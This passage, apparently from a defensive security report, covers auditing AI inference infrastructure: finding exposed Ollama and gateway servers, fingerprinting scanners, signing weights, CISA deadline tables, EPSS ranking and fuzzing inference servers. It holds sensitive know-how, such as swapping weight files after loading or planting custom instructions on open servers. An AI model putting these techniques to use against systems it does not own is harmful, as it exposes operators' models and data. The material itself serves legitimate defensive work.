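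The share of servers that are open depends on the test too. The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to over 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 57% responded to requests for text. Cisco had found 18% in September 2025, and Intruder infers an upward trend from the difference, but separate surveys by two companies are weak evidence for one. The results for Open WebUI agree more closely. Intruder found only 24 open instances among more than 12,000.

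An open server may let outsiders do more than generate text. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48% of the Ollama hosts in the SentinelLABS and Censys study supported tool calling, which lets a model request actions such as running code. The danger depends on whether a connected program carries out those requests.

### Why so many servers end up exposed

Hammouchi and Lenzini blame the assumption of a trusted network, as with Ray. Ollama normally accepts only local connections. The documented way to share it is to set its address to `0.0.0.0`, which makes it accept connections on all of the machine's network interfaces. On an office computer behind a router, this may open Ollama only to colleagues. On a cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, it opens Ollama to everyone.

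Hou and colleagues' description of Ollama as open by default is wrong for an ordinary installation but closer to the truth for containers. Ollama's official container image listens on `0.0.0.0` by default, because a program that listens only within its own container can't receive requests from outside it. The person who starts the container decides which ports to publish. Docker, the most common container software, publishes a port on all the host's network connections unless configured otherwise, which can bypass the host's firewall rules.

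Many of the exposed servers are in data centres. LeakIX found 1,686 exposed Ollama servers at Amazon and 1,004 at Hetzner, another hosting company. Some held more than 30 models, and some held privately fine-tuned ones.

### The outside check

The check should run from a machine outside the organisation's network. Firewalls often let in connections from the office, so a scan from there can't show what a stranger sees. It has five steps:

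1. List every internet address and domain name the organisation owns.
2. Probe the ports that AI software normally uses.
3. Identify the software and version from its replies.
4. Test whether a harmless request works without credentials.
5. Compare the results with the inventory.

The list in step 1 needs both IP addresses and domain names. Hou and colleagues counted more than 210,000 services without a valid domain name, so scanning only a company's websites could miss servers like these. Scanning only addresses can miss a server behind a load balancer that forwards requests by name. The list also needs refreshing just before each scan, because a cloud provider may have reassigned an old address to another customer.

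For step 2, Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* lists the usual ports, such as 11434 for Ollama, 8000 for vLLM and 1234 for LM Studio. Owners can change these, and DeepSeek's open database was on a port that a quick scan would have skipped. Checking all 65,535 ports is practical for most organisations. At 10,000 probes a second, scanning 2,000 addresses takes under four hours.

Step 4 should first request the list of models, then send a one-word prompt with the reply limited to one word. The test should never try to delete, download or change a model. The status code in the server's reply needs some interpretation.

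| Reply | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A list of models or an answer | Anyone can use the server | Close it or add a login |
| 401 or 403 | The server refused the request | Try a made-up key and the example key from the documentation |
| 404 | The page doesn't exist | Check that step 3 identified the right software |
| 400 | The server couldn't use the request | Correct the request and try again |
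| An error starting with 5, or no reply | The server is broken, busy or blocked | Try again, and record it as untested if that fails |

When a gateway refuses a request sent without a key, it is still important to test whether it accepts the example admin key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that 294 of the 3,074 gateways Wiz tested accepted that key. A test that sent no key might have marked all 294 as secure.

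In step 5, a server that answers but isn't in the inventory needs an owner. A server listed as internal shouldn't answer, so a reply usually means someone has changed a firewall rule. If a public server doesn't answer, it may be down, or something may be blocking the scanner. The team has to find out which, because a blocked scanner will report no vulnerabilities even if the server has some.

### How a scanner recognises AI software

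A fingerprint rule describes features of a program's replies that identify it. Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard* is an open-source scanner with rules for AI software, including this one for Dify, a platform for building AI applications:

`body="<title>Dify</title>" || icon="97378986"`

The rule matches if the page contains that title or if a hash of the site's small browser icon equals that number. The `||` means "or", so changing the title alone doesn't hide the program. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner first identifies the software and only then sends another request to find its version. Finding the version takes more steps for some programs, such as MLflow, where the scanner has to find a script linked from the front page, download it and search it for the version number.

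The scanner then converts the version to a standard form, because AI projects number their releases in many ways, and compares the result with its vulnerability rules. The conversion can introduce errors.

| Reported version | Converted to | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| b7824 | 7824 | None, if the rule uses build numbers too |
| latest | Higher than any real version | An old copy labelled "latest" passes as fixed |
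| 1.0.0rc1, a test release | 1.0.0 | It passes even if only the final release has the fix |
| Nothing | 0 | It appears older than every fix |

The scanner often can't find a program's version. In Hou and colleagues' sample of 384 Ollama services, only nine returned a version number when queried. When the version is unknown, Tencent's scanner reports every flaw it has on record for the program, to avoid missing a relevant one. This is reasonable for a first scan, but it can produce a long list of warnings for a fully patched server.

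Yang and colleagues sort findings by the strength of the evidence. A verified finding comes from a direct test, such as downloading an exposed settings file and checking that it contains settings. A version-based finding relies on the reported version. An inferred finding relies only on the name of the software, and 87 of the 1,443 vulnerability rules can produce only inferred findings. A team should confirm these with an inside check before it asks anyone to stop a server.

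The scanner's coverage is growing quickly. The technical report puts it at 75 components, while Cankurt (2026), in *AI-Infra-Guard*, puts it at 130 components and 1,888 vulnerability rules for version 4.5.0. The project now reports over 2,000 CVEs, according to NewReleases' *github Tencent/AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0*.

A scanner's rule count can overstate what it detects, because a rule without a matching fingerprint can never produce a warning. NewReleases' *github Tencent/AI-Infra-Guard v4.5.0* shows that the developers removed four such CVE rules and corrected mismatched capitalization in names.

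Yang and colleagues describe the rules as having "near-zero false positives", but they base this on the design and give no measured error rate for this part of the scanner. The scanner also reports every known flaw when the version is missing, which is hard to reconcile with their claim. A team can measure the accuracy on its own software by running a few old and new versions in an isolated network and checking what the scanner finds.

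Tencent's instructions include an example of scanning vLLM at `127.0.0.1`, the address a machine uses for itself. That scan can find an outdated version of vLLM but can't show whether outsiders can reach the server. The scanner has no login, and Tencent warns against putting it on a public network. A team that rents a cloud machine for the outside check should therefore block incoming connections to that machine, or strangers could read the weaknesses the scanner finds.

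### The inside check

The inside check requires an account or agent on each machine, plus a way to run tests from inside the containers.

| What to check | How | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Read those of the running server, GPU driver and container tools | A program still running an old version after an update |
| Accounts | List the user and rights of each process and container | Root, or access to the host's files |
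| Outbound access | From inside each container, try to reach a test server on the internet | Any connection the program doesn't need |
| Management and worker ports | List open ports, then try them from other machines | A port that answers machines with no need for it |
| Keys | Search images, files and process settings | A key the program doesn't need, or one that never expires |
| Image and weights | Compare their hashes with the signed ones | A difference, or a missing signature |

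An attacker who takes over a process gains its permissions. An inference server needs to read its weights and use the GPU, but it rarely needs to change its own program files or start other containers. If it runs as root in a container that can control the host's container software, a flaw in the server can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

Most inference servers also have little reason to open connections to the internet once they have their model. Blocking those connections makes it harder for attackers to download tools or send out stolen weights. A test of the block should cover both TCP and UDP, the two main ways of sending internet traffic, because a TCP-only test would miss QUIC traffic, which uses UDP port 443. Akamai recommends blocking outgoing QUIC traffic, based on its analysis of a cryptocurrency miner that attackers had put on Ollama servers.

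Monitoring programs are easy to forget because they don't handle prompts. Markovic (2026) reports in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* that hundreds of exposed GPU servers ran a vulnerable NVIDIA monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter. Crashing the tool doesn't give an attacker the model, but it cuts off the team's GPU readings, so they could overlook a cryptocurrency miner. Only the organisation's monitoring system should be able to connect to this tool.

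Management pages need their own login and a separate port or address from the one customers use. The scan should record whether the login is turned on, because flaws like Bifrost's depend on that setting. The Hacker News lists `transports/v2.1.0` as Bifrost's fixed release, but a version number alone doesn't show which servers were open.

Many programs receive keys through environment variables, which are settings that a process gets when it starts. Other processes under the same account can often read these variables, and the credential-stealing program that the InferD decoy recorded searched them first. A gateway has to hold keys for the services it calls, but the inference servers behind it usually don't need those keys. Moving the keys to a separate secret store that grants only short-lived access reduces what an attacker can collect, but someone who controls the gateway can still use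 any keys it can request while they control it.

### Checking that the right model is running

A server can report a version with no known vulnerabilities and still be running files the team didn't approve. After building and scanning a container image, the team signs its hash. The cluster then checks the signature and starts the image by its hash, not by a movable label such as `latest`. Kubernetes reports the hash of each running container's image, so a scanner can compare it with the approved list.

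Weights are often too large to include in the image, so they need their own check:

1. After testing the model, the team lists all its files with a hash for each one.
2. An authorised account signs the list.
3. When the server starts, a program checks the signature and the signer's identity.
4. It hashes the files and stops the server if any hash is wrong or any file is missing or extra.

Reading a 140-gigabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second takes 70 seconds, so a team can usually afford to do this at every start.

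The list has to cover more than the weights, because adapters, tokenizer settings and system prompts can also change the model's behaviour. insecurestack warns in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* that anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can create a model with their own instructions. A check of the original weights would still pass. The scanner should also query the server for its loaded models and adapters and compare them with the approved list.

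An image from last year can have a valid signature and a serious flaw, so the cluster needs a current list of approved releases as well as signature checks. If engineers compress the weights to save memory, the hashes change, and the compressed copy needs its own tests and signature.

Hashing the files on disk doesn't show what is in the GPU's memory. An attacker could swap a file, wait for the server to load it, then put the original back. Storing weights where the server can read but not change them makes this harder. An attacker with root access could also tamper with the checking program, so another machine should occasionally check the stored files.

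### A patched server that anyone can use

Suppose an engineer rents a cloud GPU machine, installs the newest version of Ollama and sets it to listen on `0.0.0.0` so that two colleagues can use it. The machine has a public address, and its firewall allows port 11434. A version scan finds no known flaws, so the server passes.

Without a login, the outside check gets a list of models that includes the company's own fine-tuned model. The one-word prompt also works. A stranger could use the GPU, delete the models or possibly copy the fine-tuned one, all without exploiting a flaw in Ollama's code.

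insecurestack recommends limiting Ollama to its own machine again, or putting it behind a VPN or a reverse proxy with a login. If the engineer adds a proxy but leaves port 11434 open, people can simply go around it. The outside check should therefore test both the new address and the old port before anyone closes the finding.

### A vulnerable server that nobody can reach

Suppose a company uses vLLM 0.24.0 with a Nemotron-VL model to caption its own photographs. A version scan reports the image flaw that can fill the server's memory.

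The outside check finds nothing. The inside check shows that vLLM accepts connections only from its own machine, where one program sends it photographs from a folder that three employees can change. The flaw still needs fixing, but the server can probably wait until the exposed Ollama machine is fixed, because a stranger has no way to send vLLM an image.

If the company starts captioning photographs that customers upload to its website, those images will pass into the folder and on to vLLM, even though the port is still closed. A scanner that looks only at network connections would still report the server as unreachable, so someone has to trace where the server's input comes from.

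### What isolation protects against

Isolation reduces the number of people who can try to exploit a flaw, including one that nobody has reported yet. For example, strangers could not reach caches that kept LMCache's local-only default, even before a fix existed. A scan for known CVEs could not have protected those caches before the flaw was reported.

Restricting connections inside the network limits how far an attacker can get from one machine. Suppose 40 machines can connect to a shared cache but only two inference servers use it. Blocking the other 38 leaves two machines from which an attacker can connect to the cache, instead of 40. This has to be checked from inside the network, because the cache looks closed from the internet whether or not those 38 machines are blocked.

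Isolation does little against harmful input of a kind the system is meant to accept. A gateway can pass a malicious image to a server with no public address, and a server with no internet access can still load a poisoned model from internal storage. Blocking outgoing connections doesn't stop an attacker from putting stolen data in the reply to a request. The program that the decoy recorded would have sent data out this way.

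Isolated servers also tend to get less attention, and their software can fall years behind. A single firewall change can expose all those old flaws. Teams should keep patching these servers and repeat the outside check after every network change.

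## Ranking the findings and fixing them in time

A scan of a large AI system can return thousands of findings, most of which attackers will never use. According to Rapid7, attackers exploited 0.8% of disclosed flaws in 2025. The hard part is predicting which flaws they will exploit.

### Why severity alone ranks badly

A CVSS base score reflects properties of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how hard the attack is, and how much the attacker could read, change or stop. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and many flaws get the same score.

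Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested what happens when a team ranks by severity. They took 38,368 CVEs published between mid-March and December 2025 and reconstructed the scores each one had 30 days after publication. They assumed a team had time to examine only 5% of the CVEs, or 1,919. They then checked which CVEs CISA added to its KEV catalog over the next 180 days and found 40.

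The 1,919 CVEs with the highest severity scores included only five of the 40. Picking the same number at random would have caught two on average. CVEs that scored exactly 9.8 filled 1,678 of the places, and not all CVEs with that score fit. The researchers broke the tie by publication date, so the date determined most of what the team would look at. Even the best possible tie-break would have caught only nine of the 40.

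A severity score still helps a team judge what an attacker could do with a flaw. But a team that fixed only flaws scored 7 or higher would have ignored the Starlette flaw, scored 6.5, that attackers used against LiteLLM gateways. It would also have to decide what to do with unscored flaws.

### Other ways to rank

| Method | Question it answers | Answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | How much harm could an attacker do? | 0 to 10 | Ignores whether attackers are interested |
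| EPSS | How likely is it that someone will exploit this flaw in the next 30 days? | 0 to 100%, updated daily | Ignores the harm and the owner's defences |
| KEV catalog | Does CISA know of attackers exploiting it? | Listed or not | The listing comes after the first attacks |
| Decision tree | What should the owner do, and how soon? | An action or a deadline | Depends on someone choosing the right questions |

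EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited. It comes from FIRST, the association of security teams that also maintains CVSS. Its inputs include the flaw's age, the vendor, mentions online and whether exploit code is public (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*). A score of 3% is the estimated chance that the flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world, not on a particular company's server.

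Low scores can also add up. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) extends the 30-day estimate to a year by assuming that it stays constant, so a 5% chance every 30 days becomes about 46% over a year.

The evidence on EPSS is mixed. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a paper by its developers, reports that version 3 could flag 67.8% of exploited flaws, and that 78.5% of the flaws it flagged were exploited. For CVSS the figures were 32.3% and 6.5%. But the test covered all published vulnerabilities, including old ones, and predicting that attackers will keep using an old flaw is probably easier than predicting that they will start using a new one.

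On the newer flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, EPSS caught 16 of the 40, many more than CVSS but still a minority. For CVEs from the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught three of 11 and CVSS caught four, too small a sample to show which is better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither score's list. The test also leaves out flaws that CISA listed within 30 days of publication, so it can't show how well either score predicts the fastest attacks. FIRST has since replaced the version of EPSS they tested, and began publishing version 5 on 15 June 2026.

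A high EPSS cutoff misses many flaws that attackers exploit. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they studied ever scored above 50% before CISA listed them. One of Martinuz and Ceravolo's examples, CVE-2025-68613, scored only 3.5% a week after publication, which still put it in the top 5%. By day 30 it had risen to 64%, and CISA listed it 52 days later. EPSS is therefore better for ranking findings, and re-ranking them daily, than for deciding which to ignore.

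EPSS may also work less well for AI software. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) argues that EPSS favours flaws that show up often in records of attacks. An inference-server cache that few organisations monitor probably produces few such records.

The KEV catalog lists flaws that are known to have been exploited, rather than predicting which ones will be. It held more than 1,500 CVEs in February 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it's safe, especially in the first days after the flaw is published.

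A decision tree combines several of these facts. The best-known kind is SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which turns the answers to a few questions into an action. A tree doesn't forecast anything, so nobody can measure its accuracy as they can with EPSS. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, CISA's earlier SSVC tree and a fourth system on 600 Microsoft flaws and found very little agreement, which isn't surprising because the systems measure different things. A team should therefore choose one procedure before the findings arrive, so that people can't pick whichever score supports what they already wanted to do.

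### CISA's table of deadlines

CISA used to recommend deadlines by severity alone, with 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high ones. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the binding directive of 10 June, uses a decision tree with four yes-or-no questions:

1. **Exposure.** Can strangers reach the machine over a public network?
2. **Known exploitation.** Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
3. **Automation.** Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to exploiting it?
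4. **Control.** Does the attacker gain total control of the software, or total access to the system's information, as opposed to something more limited?

Exposure depends on the machine, so the machine's owner has to assess it. CISA publishes answers to the other three questions, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found that only 45.8% of CVEs had CISA's answers on automation and control when the directive came out. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing answers, and agencies that don't buy them have to work them out themselves.

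Four questions give 16 combinations of answers. The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in.

| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In KEV, exposed** | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check | 14 days |
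| **In KEV, not exposed** | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Not in KEV, exposed** | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| **Not in KEV, not exposed** | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

Any flaw with at least three of the four danger signs has a three-day deadline. A KEV listing counts for more than the other signs, because it sets a deadline of 14 days on its own, while exposure or automation alone sets one of 60 days. "Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be a year away.

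The check for a break-in applies to KEV flaws that give an attacker total control and are also exposed, automatable or both. Staff need to save evidence before patching, because restarting a server to install a patch erases its memory, and replacing a container can delete an intruder's files. Under CISA's recommended schedule, as described by Inside Privacy, staff work out within two hours of the KEV listing whether the check applies. They save the contents of memory and then patch, both within the first day. They analyse the evidence on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third.

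### Whom the directive binds

The directive binds US federal civilian agencies and covers systems that other organisations run for them. It excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. It binds contractors only if their contracts require it, though CISA has told agencies to review those contracts. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there are no results yet on how well the full table works.

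A private AI developer without government customers has no duty to follow it. CISA recommends the approach to everyone, and the table is worth borrowing because it is public, short and hard to dispute. A developer that sells a FedRAMP-certified cloud service has less choice, because FedRAMP's own rules include the deadlines.

### Four findings in the table

Suppose an AI company's scans find these four flaws, all invented.

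| Finding | In KEV | Exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public gateway runs commands from anyone | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| An internal experiment tracker leaks some of its data | Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| A GPU driver on a training node lets a logged-in user become administrator | No | No | No | Total | Next upgrade |
| An image-reading library can crash, in a stored container image that nobody runs | No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |

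The gateway rightly comes first. If the company takes it off the internet, the answer on exposure changes to "no" and the deadline moves from three days to 60, which gives the team time to test the patch properly. They should still check the gateway's logs, because an attacker may have got in while it was public.

The longer deadline applies only while the facts behind it hold. If CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog, the deadline returns to three days plus a check for a break-in, even though the gateway is offline. The other deadlines can change too. Opening the tracker to the internet would cut its deadline from 14 days to three, and starting the stored image on a public server would cut the library's from 60 days to 14.

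The security firm runZero points out that the meaning of "exposed" is open to dispute. Under CERT/CC's definition, a machine is exposed if strangers can access it. That might exclude a captioning server that has no public address but processes photographs from a public website.

### What the table leaves out

The training node has the longest deadline of the four, but a breach there may harm the company most. If the node holds the weights of an unreleased model, one careless or dishonest user could leak them. The stored image, which contains nothing secret and isn't running, gets a shorter deadline.

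This happens because none of the four questions covers what the machine is for. CISA's earlier SSVC tree included how important the system was to the organisation's work and to public well-being. An AI developer can add a similar question, for example by giving a finding the next shorter deadline if the machine holds unreleased weights, users' prompts or keys that open other systems. The training node would then have 60 days. The company should write the rule down in advance, because otherwise owners will argue that their machines are exceptions.

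The table also can't properly rank a flaw without a CVE number, because the KEV catalog only lists flaws that have one. Much of what earlier scans find has no CVE number, including open storage buckets, leaked keys, Ollama servers without a login and mistakes in the company's own code. For these flaws, the team can replace the KEV question with a broader one, such as whether attackers are known to use this kind of mistake. For an open Ollama server with nothing else on it, the answers would be yes, exposed, automatable and partial, which gives a deadline of three days, but closing the port takes minutes, so there is no reason to wait that long.

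Like most scanners, the table also judges flaws one at a time, so it can miss minor ones that are dangerous together.

### FedRAMP's response times

FedRAMP requires cloud providers to fix KEV flaws by the directive's deadlines unless they have valid technical reasons not to. It also lets them mitigate a flaw, which means making it harder to exploit without removing it. If the mitigation stops attackers from reaching the flaw over the internet or automating the attack, the provider may not need to fix it fully.

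FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) settles the argument about the captioning server. Its test is whether harmful data from the internet can reach the flaw, even if nobody outside can connect to the machine. A provider can change the result by filtering out that data before it gets there.

Providers must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence that attackers can't. This default supplies an answer where CISA hasn't published one. Changing the answer from "no" to "yes" shortens the deadline in six of the eight possible cases. The training node's deadline would move from the next upgrade to 60 days, or to 14 days with the extra rule for valuable machines.

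FedRAMP recommends that providers evaluate a new finding within 14 days for Class A certification, seven for Class B, five for Class C and two for Class D. Only Class D's limit is shorter than three days. A Class C provider that took the full five days to evaluate each finding would miss its most urgent deadlines before it knew they applied, so it needs a quick first check for KEV flaws and exposed machines.

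Providers also rate how badly exploitation could affect government customers, from N0 (almost certainly no effect) to N5 (a debilitating effect on more than one agency). If a flaw is reachable from the internet, likely exploitable and rated N4 or N5, Class C and D providers should treat it as a reportable incident until they bring the rating down to N3.

FedRAMP's notes say that most flaws scanners find are unlikely to be exploitable in practice. Despite the tension, this is compatible with a rule that assumes automation, because the provider has to show why a flaw is harmless and can't leave the question open.

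### Choosing a fix

Every finding needs one named owner who can change the system. If 300 servers start from the same container image, they need one repair to the image and one owner, not 300 tickets. FedRAMP recommends grouping findings this way.

The owner then decides whether to patch at once or mitigate first. Patching is better if a tested version is ready and a restart would cause little disruption. Mitigating first makes sense if no patch exists, or if patching would stop a long training run. Mitigation might mean closing a port, switching off the flawed feature or blocking a type of file at the gateway. The owner should test the mitigation by repeating the scan that found the flaw, from where an attacker would be.

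### Testing the model after an update

Updating an inference server or GPU driver can change the model's answers even though its weights stay the same. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and new software may change the order. The difference usually has no visible effect, but if two words are almost equally likely to come next, it can change which one the model picks, and every word after that may differ.

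Requiring the new version to match the old answers exactly is therefore too strict. It is better to run a fixed set of prompts through the old version twice to measure how much its answers vary, then compare the new version's answers with the old ones. If they differ by more than the old version's two runs did, the difference needs an explanation before the update proceeds. The set should include prompts the model ought to refuse, long documents, images if the model accepts them, and requests that use tools.

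Updates need testing for speed and memory use under realistic load. If an update makes each of 200 servers 5% slower, the company needs about 11 more servers to handle the same traffic. An update that uses slightly more memory may pass a test with short prompts and then crash servers on long ones.

### Rolling out and rechecking

With 200 servers, the team might update two, then 20, then the rest, comparing the updated servers' error rates and speed with those of the old ones at each stage. If the update has a rare fault that breaks one request in 1,000, the team has a 99% chance of seeing it within 5,000 requests. A busy service handles that many in minutes, so the team can update in stages even with a three-day deadline.

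The team should keep the old version in case the new one fails, but reverting to it restores the flaw. Any mitigation should stay in place until every server has the patch and the team is sure it won't need to revert.

After the rollout, a new scan has to confirm that the flaw is gone. It should check both the running version and the image from which new servers will start. Many services add servers automatically when traffic rises, and if those still use the old image, the flaw can return after the ticket is closed.

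Some flaws will remain unfixed, and the developer should record each one as an exception, with the reason, the owner, the mitigation and an end date. FedRAMP requires providers to label a flaw "accepted" if they haven't fully mitigated or fixed it, or won't, within 192 days of evaluating it, and to explain why. Exceptions without an end date tend to become permanent, so a similar rule would suit any AI developer.

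### How fast organisations patch

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) suggests that most organisations are far from meeting deadlines like these. The median time to fully fix a KEV flaw was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. That is about three times the directive's longest deadline for KEV flaws, which is 14 days. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38%.

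Exploiting a vulnerability was also the most common way into an organisation, at 31% of breaches. CyberScoop reports that the figure was 20% a year earlier. It adds that the patching data cover more than 13,000 organisations, and that the median number of KEV flaws an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16. Each flaw can be on thousands of machines, so fixing even 16 a year, about one every three weeks, can be a lot of work.

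*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail from Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected machines and programs still had it, up from 27% in 2024. Yet the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. Verizon's figure is 43 days, probably because the two count different things. Qualys appears to count each repair separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when the organisation has dealt with it completely. Most repairs can be quick while the last few take months, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine or program.

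Abbasi blames the volume of these findings, which rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations made more repairs than ever but still fell behind. Verizon suggested that the data may show a natural limit on the speed of patching that depends on human approval. That's possible, but four years of data can't establish a limit, and Qualys sells the automation that Abbasi recommends for overcoming it.

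### How fast attackers move

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw is now minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch is released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and minus seven in 2025.

The figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few very early attacks can lower the mean a lot, so it doesn't show that a typical flaw is attacked before its patch is released. Patching is still useful after the first attacks, because attackers start exploiting a flaw at different times. Help Net Security describes a SharePoint flaw that at least two groups exploited before Microsoft's patches. Three other groups exploited it afterwards, and quick patching would have kept them out.

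Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of 7 or higher that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time from publication to a KEV listing fell from 8.5 days to five. A listing comes after the first attack, so the five-day median overstates how long defenders have.

### Are three-day deadlines realistic?

CISA argues that the three-day deadline applies to very few flaws. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that only 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed fixing that quickly, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CISA's Chris Butera said the agency chose three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet that deadline. CISA also offers to help agencies check for break-ins.

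The 1% figure is the best argument for the table, because it means that a team fixing the urgent findings can put off most of the rest. But 1% of 50,000 findings is still 500, and an AI company with many public servers could have a larger share of urgent findings than a government agency does.

Agencies can meet the three-day deadline by fixing a vulnerable system, disabling it or taking it off the internet, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026). But these are calendar days, so a deadline that starts on a Friday can run out on Monday. CISA has already used such short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one that left agencies two days.

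*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The firm objects that the timelines assume a patch or mitigation already exists, and that the guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch or attacks that begin before a KEV listing. It also worries that people will treat the table as a standard for every organisation.

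The objection about missing patches is strong for AI software. LMCache's critical flaw had no fix when JFrog disclosed it, and Ray went years without a login. Three days is a reasonable limit for blocking attackers' access to flaws like these, but the repair may have to come later.

Rushing a fix is also risky. Skipping the tests could break a service that millions of people use. PyPI's suggested three-day wait before installing new releases would use up the whole deadline, so a team needs to decide beforehand who can waive it for a security fix and how that person will check that the release is genuine.

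## Finding what the scans miss

Most of the scans so far look for known flaws. To find unreported ones, a team can search for variants of known flaws, run the software on many generated inputs, or have an AI model read the code.

### Variants of known flaws

A variant repeats an old mistake in different code. AI software is a good place to look for variants because so many projects do the same jobs. Dong and colleagues surveyed 688 repositories of AI infrastructure software and 251 publicly known flaws and found the same mistakes in several projects. Eleven flaws in seven projects let an attacker choose a web address for the server to fetch, as in the MLflow attack. Nine flaws in five projects involved unsafe loading of model files. All 251 flaws come from 18 projects, so the survey can't show how common these mistakes are in the rest.

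The ms-swift flaw mentioned earlier is a variant of LLaMA-Factory's adapter flaw. In LLaMA-Factory, the adapter's location passes from the web form to the loading code through a series of function calls. ms-swift puts the location into a command that starts a second program, which loads the adapter. An analyser that follows function calls would not trace the location past that command. A search for copied code would also miss the flaw, because the two projects wrote this part differently.

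Dong and colleagues found the ms-swift flaw with INFRASCOPE, a tool they released in May 2026. It starts from a known flaw and divides the search among three AI agents:

1. **The modelling agent** describes the known flaw, including where the attacker's input enters, what it reaches and which check is missing. It also maps what each part of the new project does.
2. **The inspection agent** starts with the parts that do the same job as the flawed code. It then reads the parts directly connected to those, and finally everything else. It keeps notes on what it has ruled out, because a language model can only work with a limited amount of text at once.
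3. **The verification agent** checks each suspected flaw against the code and, where possible, tries to exploit it in an isolated container.

In a test on 20 projects, INFRASCOPE started from eight known flaws and made 31 reports, of which 24 (77%) were correct. Claude Code made 64 reports on the same task, of which 25 (39%) were correct, and used more than seven times as many tokens. Both ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the test compares two ways of organising a search and doesn't show how well Anthropic's own models would do.

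INFRASCOPE also missed 45 of the 69 flaws in the test, mostly because it didn't reach the right files. The researchers had limited it to three rounds of reading per project. When they raised the limit for one project, GPT-SoVITS, INFRASCOPE found the remaining flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost.

Most of the false reports involved features that are supposed to run code, such as a notebook tool. As with Ray, whether such a feature is a flaw depends on who can reach it, which the code alone often can't show.

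Whenever someone reports a serious flaw in its software, a team can do the same kind of search for that mistake in its own code and in similar packages. Finding no variants is weak evidence that none exist when the tool catches only about a third of them.

### Fuzzing an inference server

Fuzzing means sending a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Traditional fuzzers alter the bytes of a file or message and wait for a crash. They can miss flaws in inference servers, which process many users' requests together and may fail only when certain requests overlap.

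*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that generates timed sequences of requests. For example, a sequence might send a long request, then two more a few milliseconds later, then cancel the first. GRIEF runs each sequence on a test server and monitors response times, memory and the cache. It keeps the sequences that cause strange behaviour or heavy strain, and makes new ones by shifting the timing, adding or removing requests, and joining parts of different sequences.

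A crash is easy to recognise, but a wrong answer is harder because a model's answers can vary for innocent reasons. GRIEF first flags anything suspicious, such as a long delay, a corrupted answer or memory that the server doesn't release. It then replays the sequence with random word choice switched off. If the answer changes, GRIEF finds the first token that differs and calculates:

**gap = log-probability of the new token − log-probability of the old token**

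Both probabilities come from the replay. If they are 51% and 49%, the gap between their natural logs is only 0.04, and a rounding difference could have changed the choice, so GRIEF dismisses the case. If they are 98% and 0.01%, the gap is about 9.2, which rounding can't plausibly explain.

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a small model.

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed by the developers |
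|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts the answer to another | 7 | 7 |
| One request slows down everyone else | 4 | 2 |
| The server crashes or stops responding | 2 | 1 |

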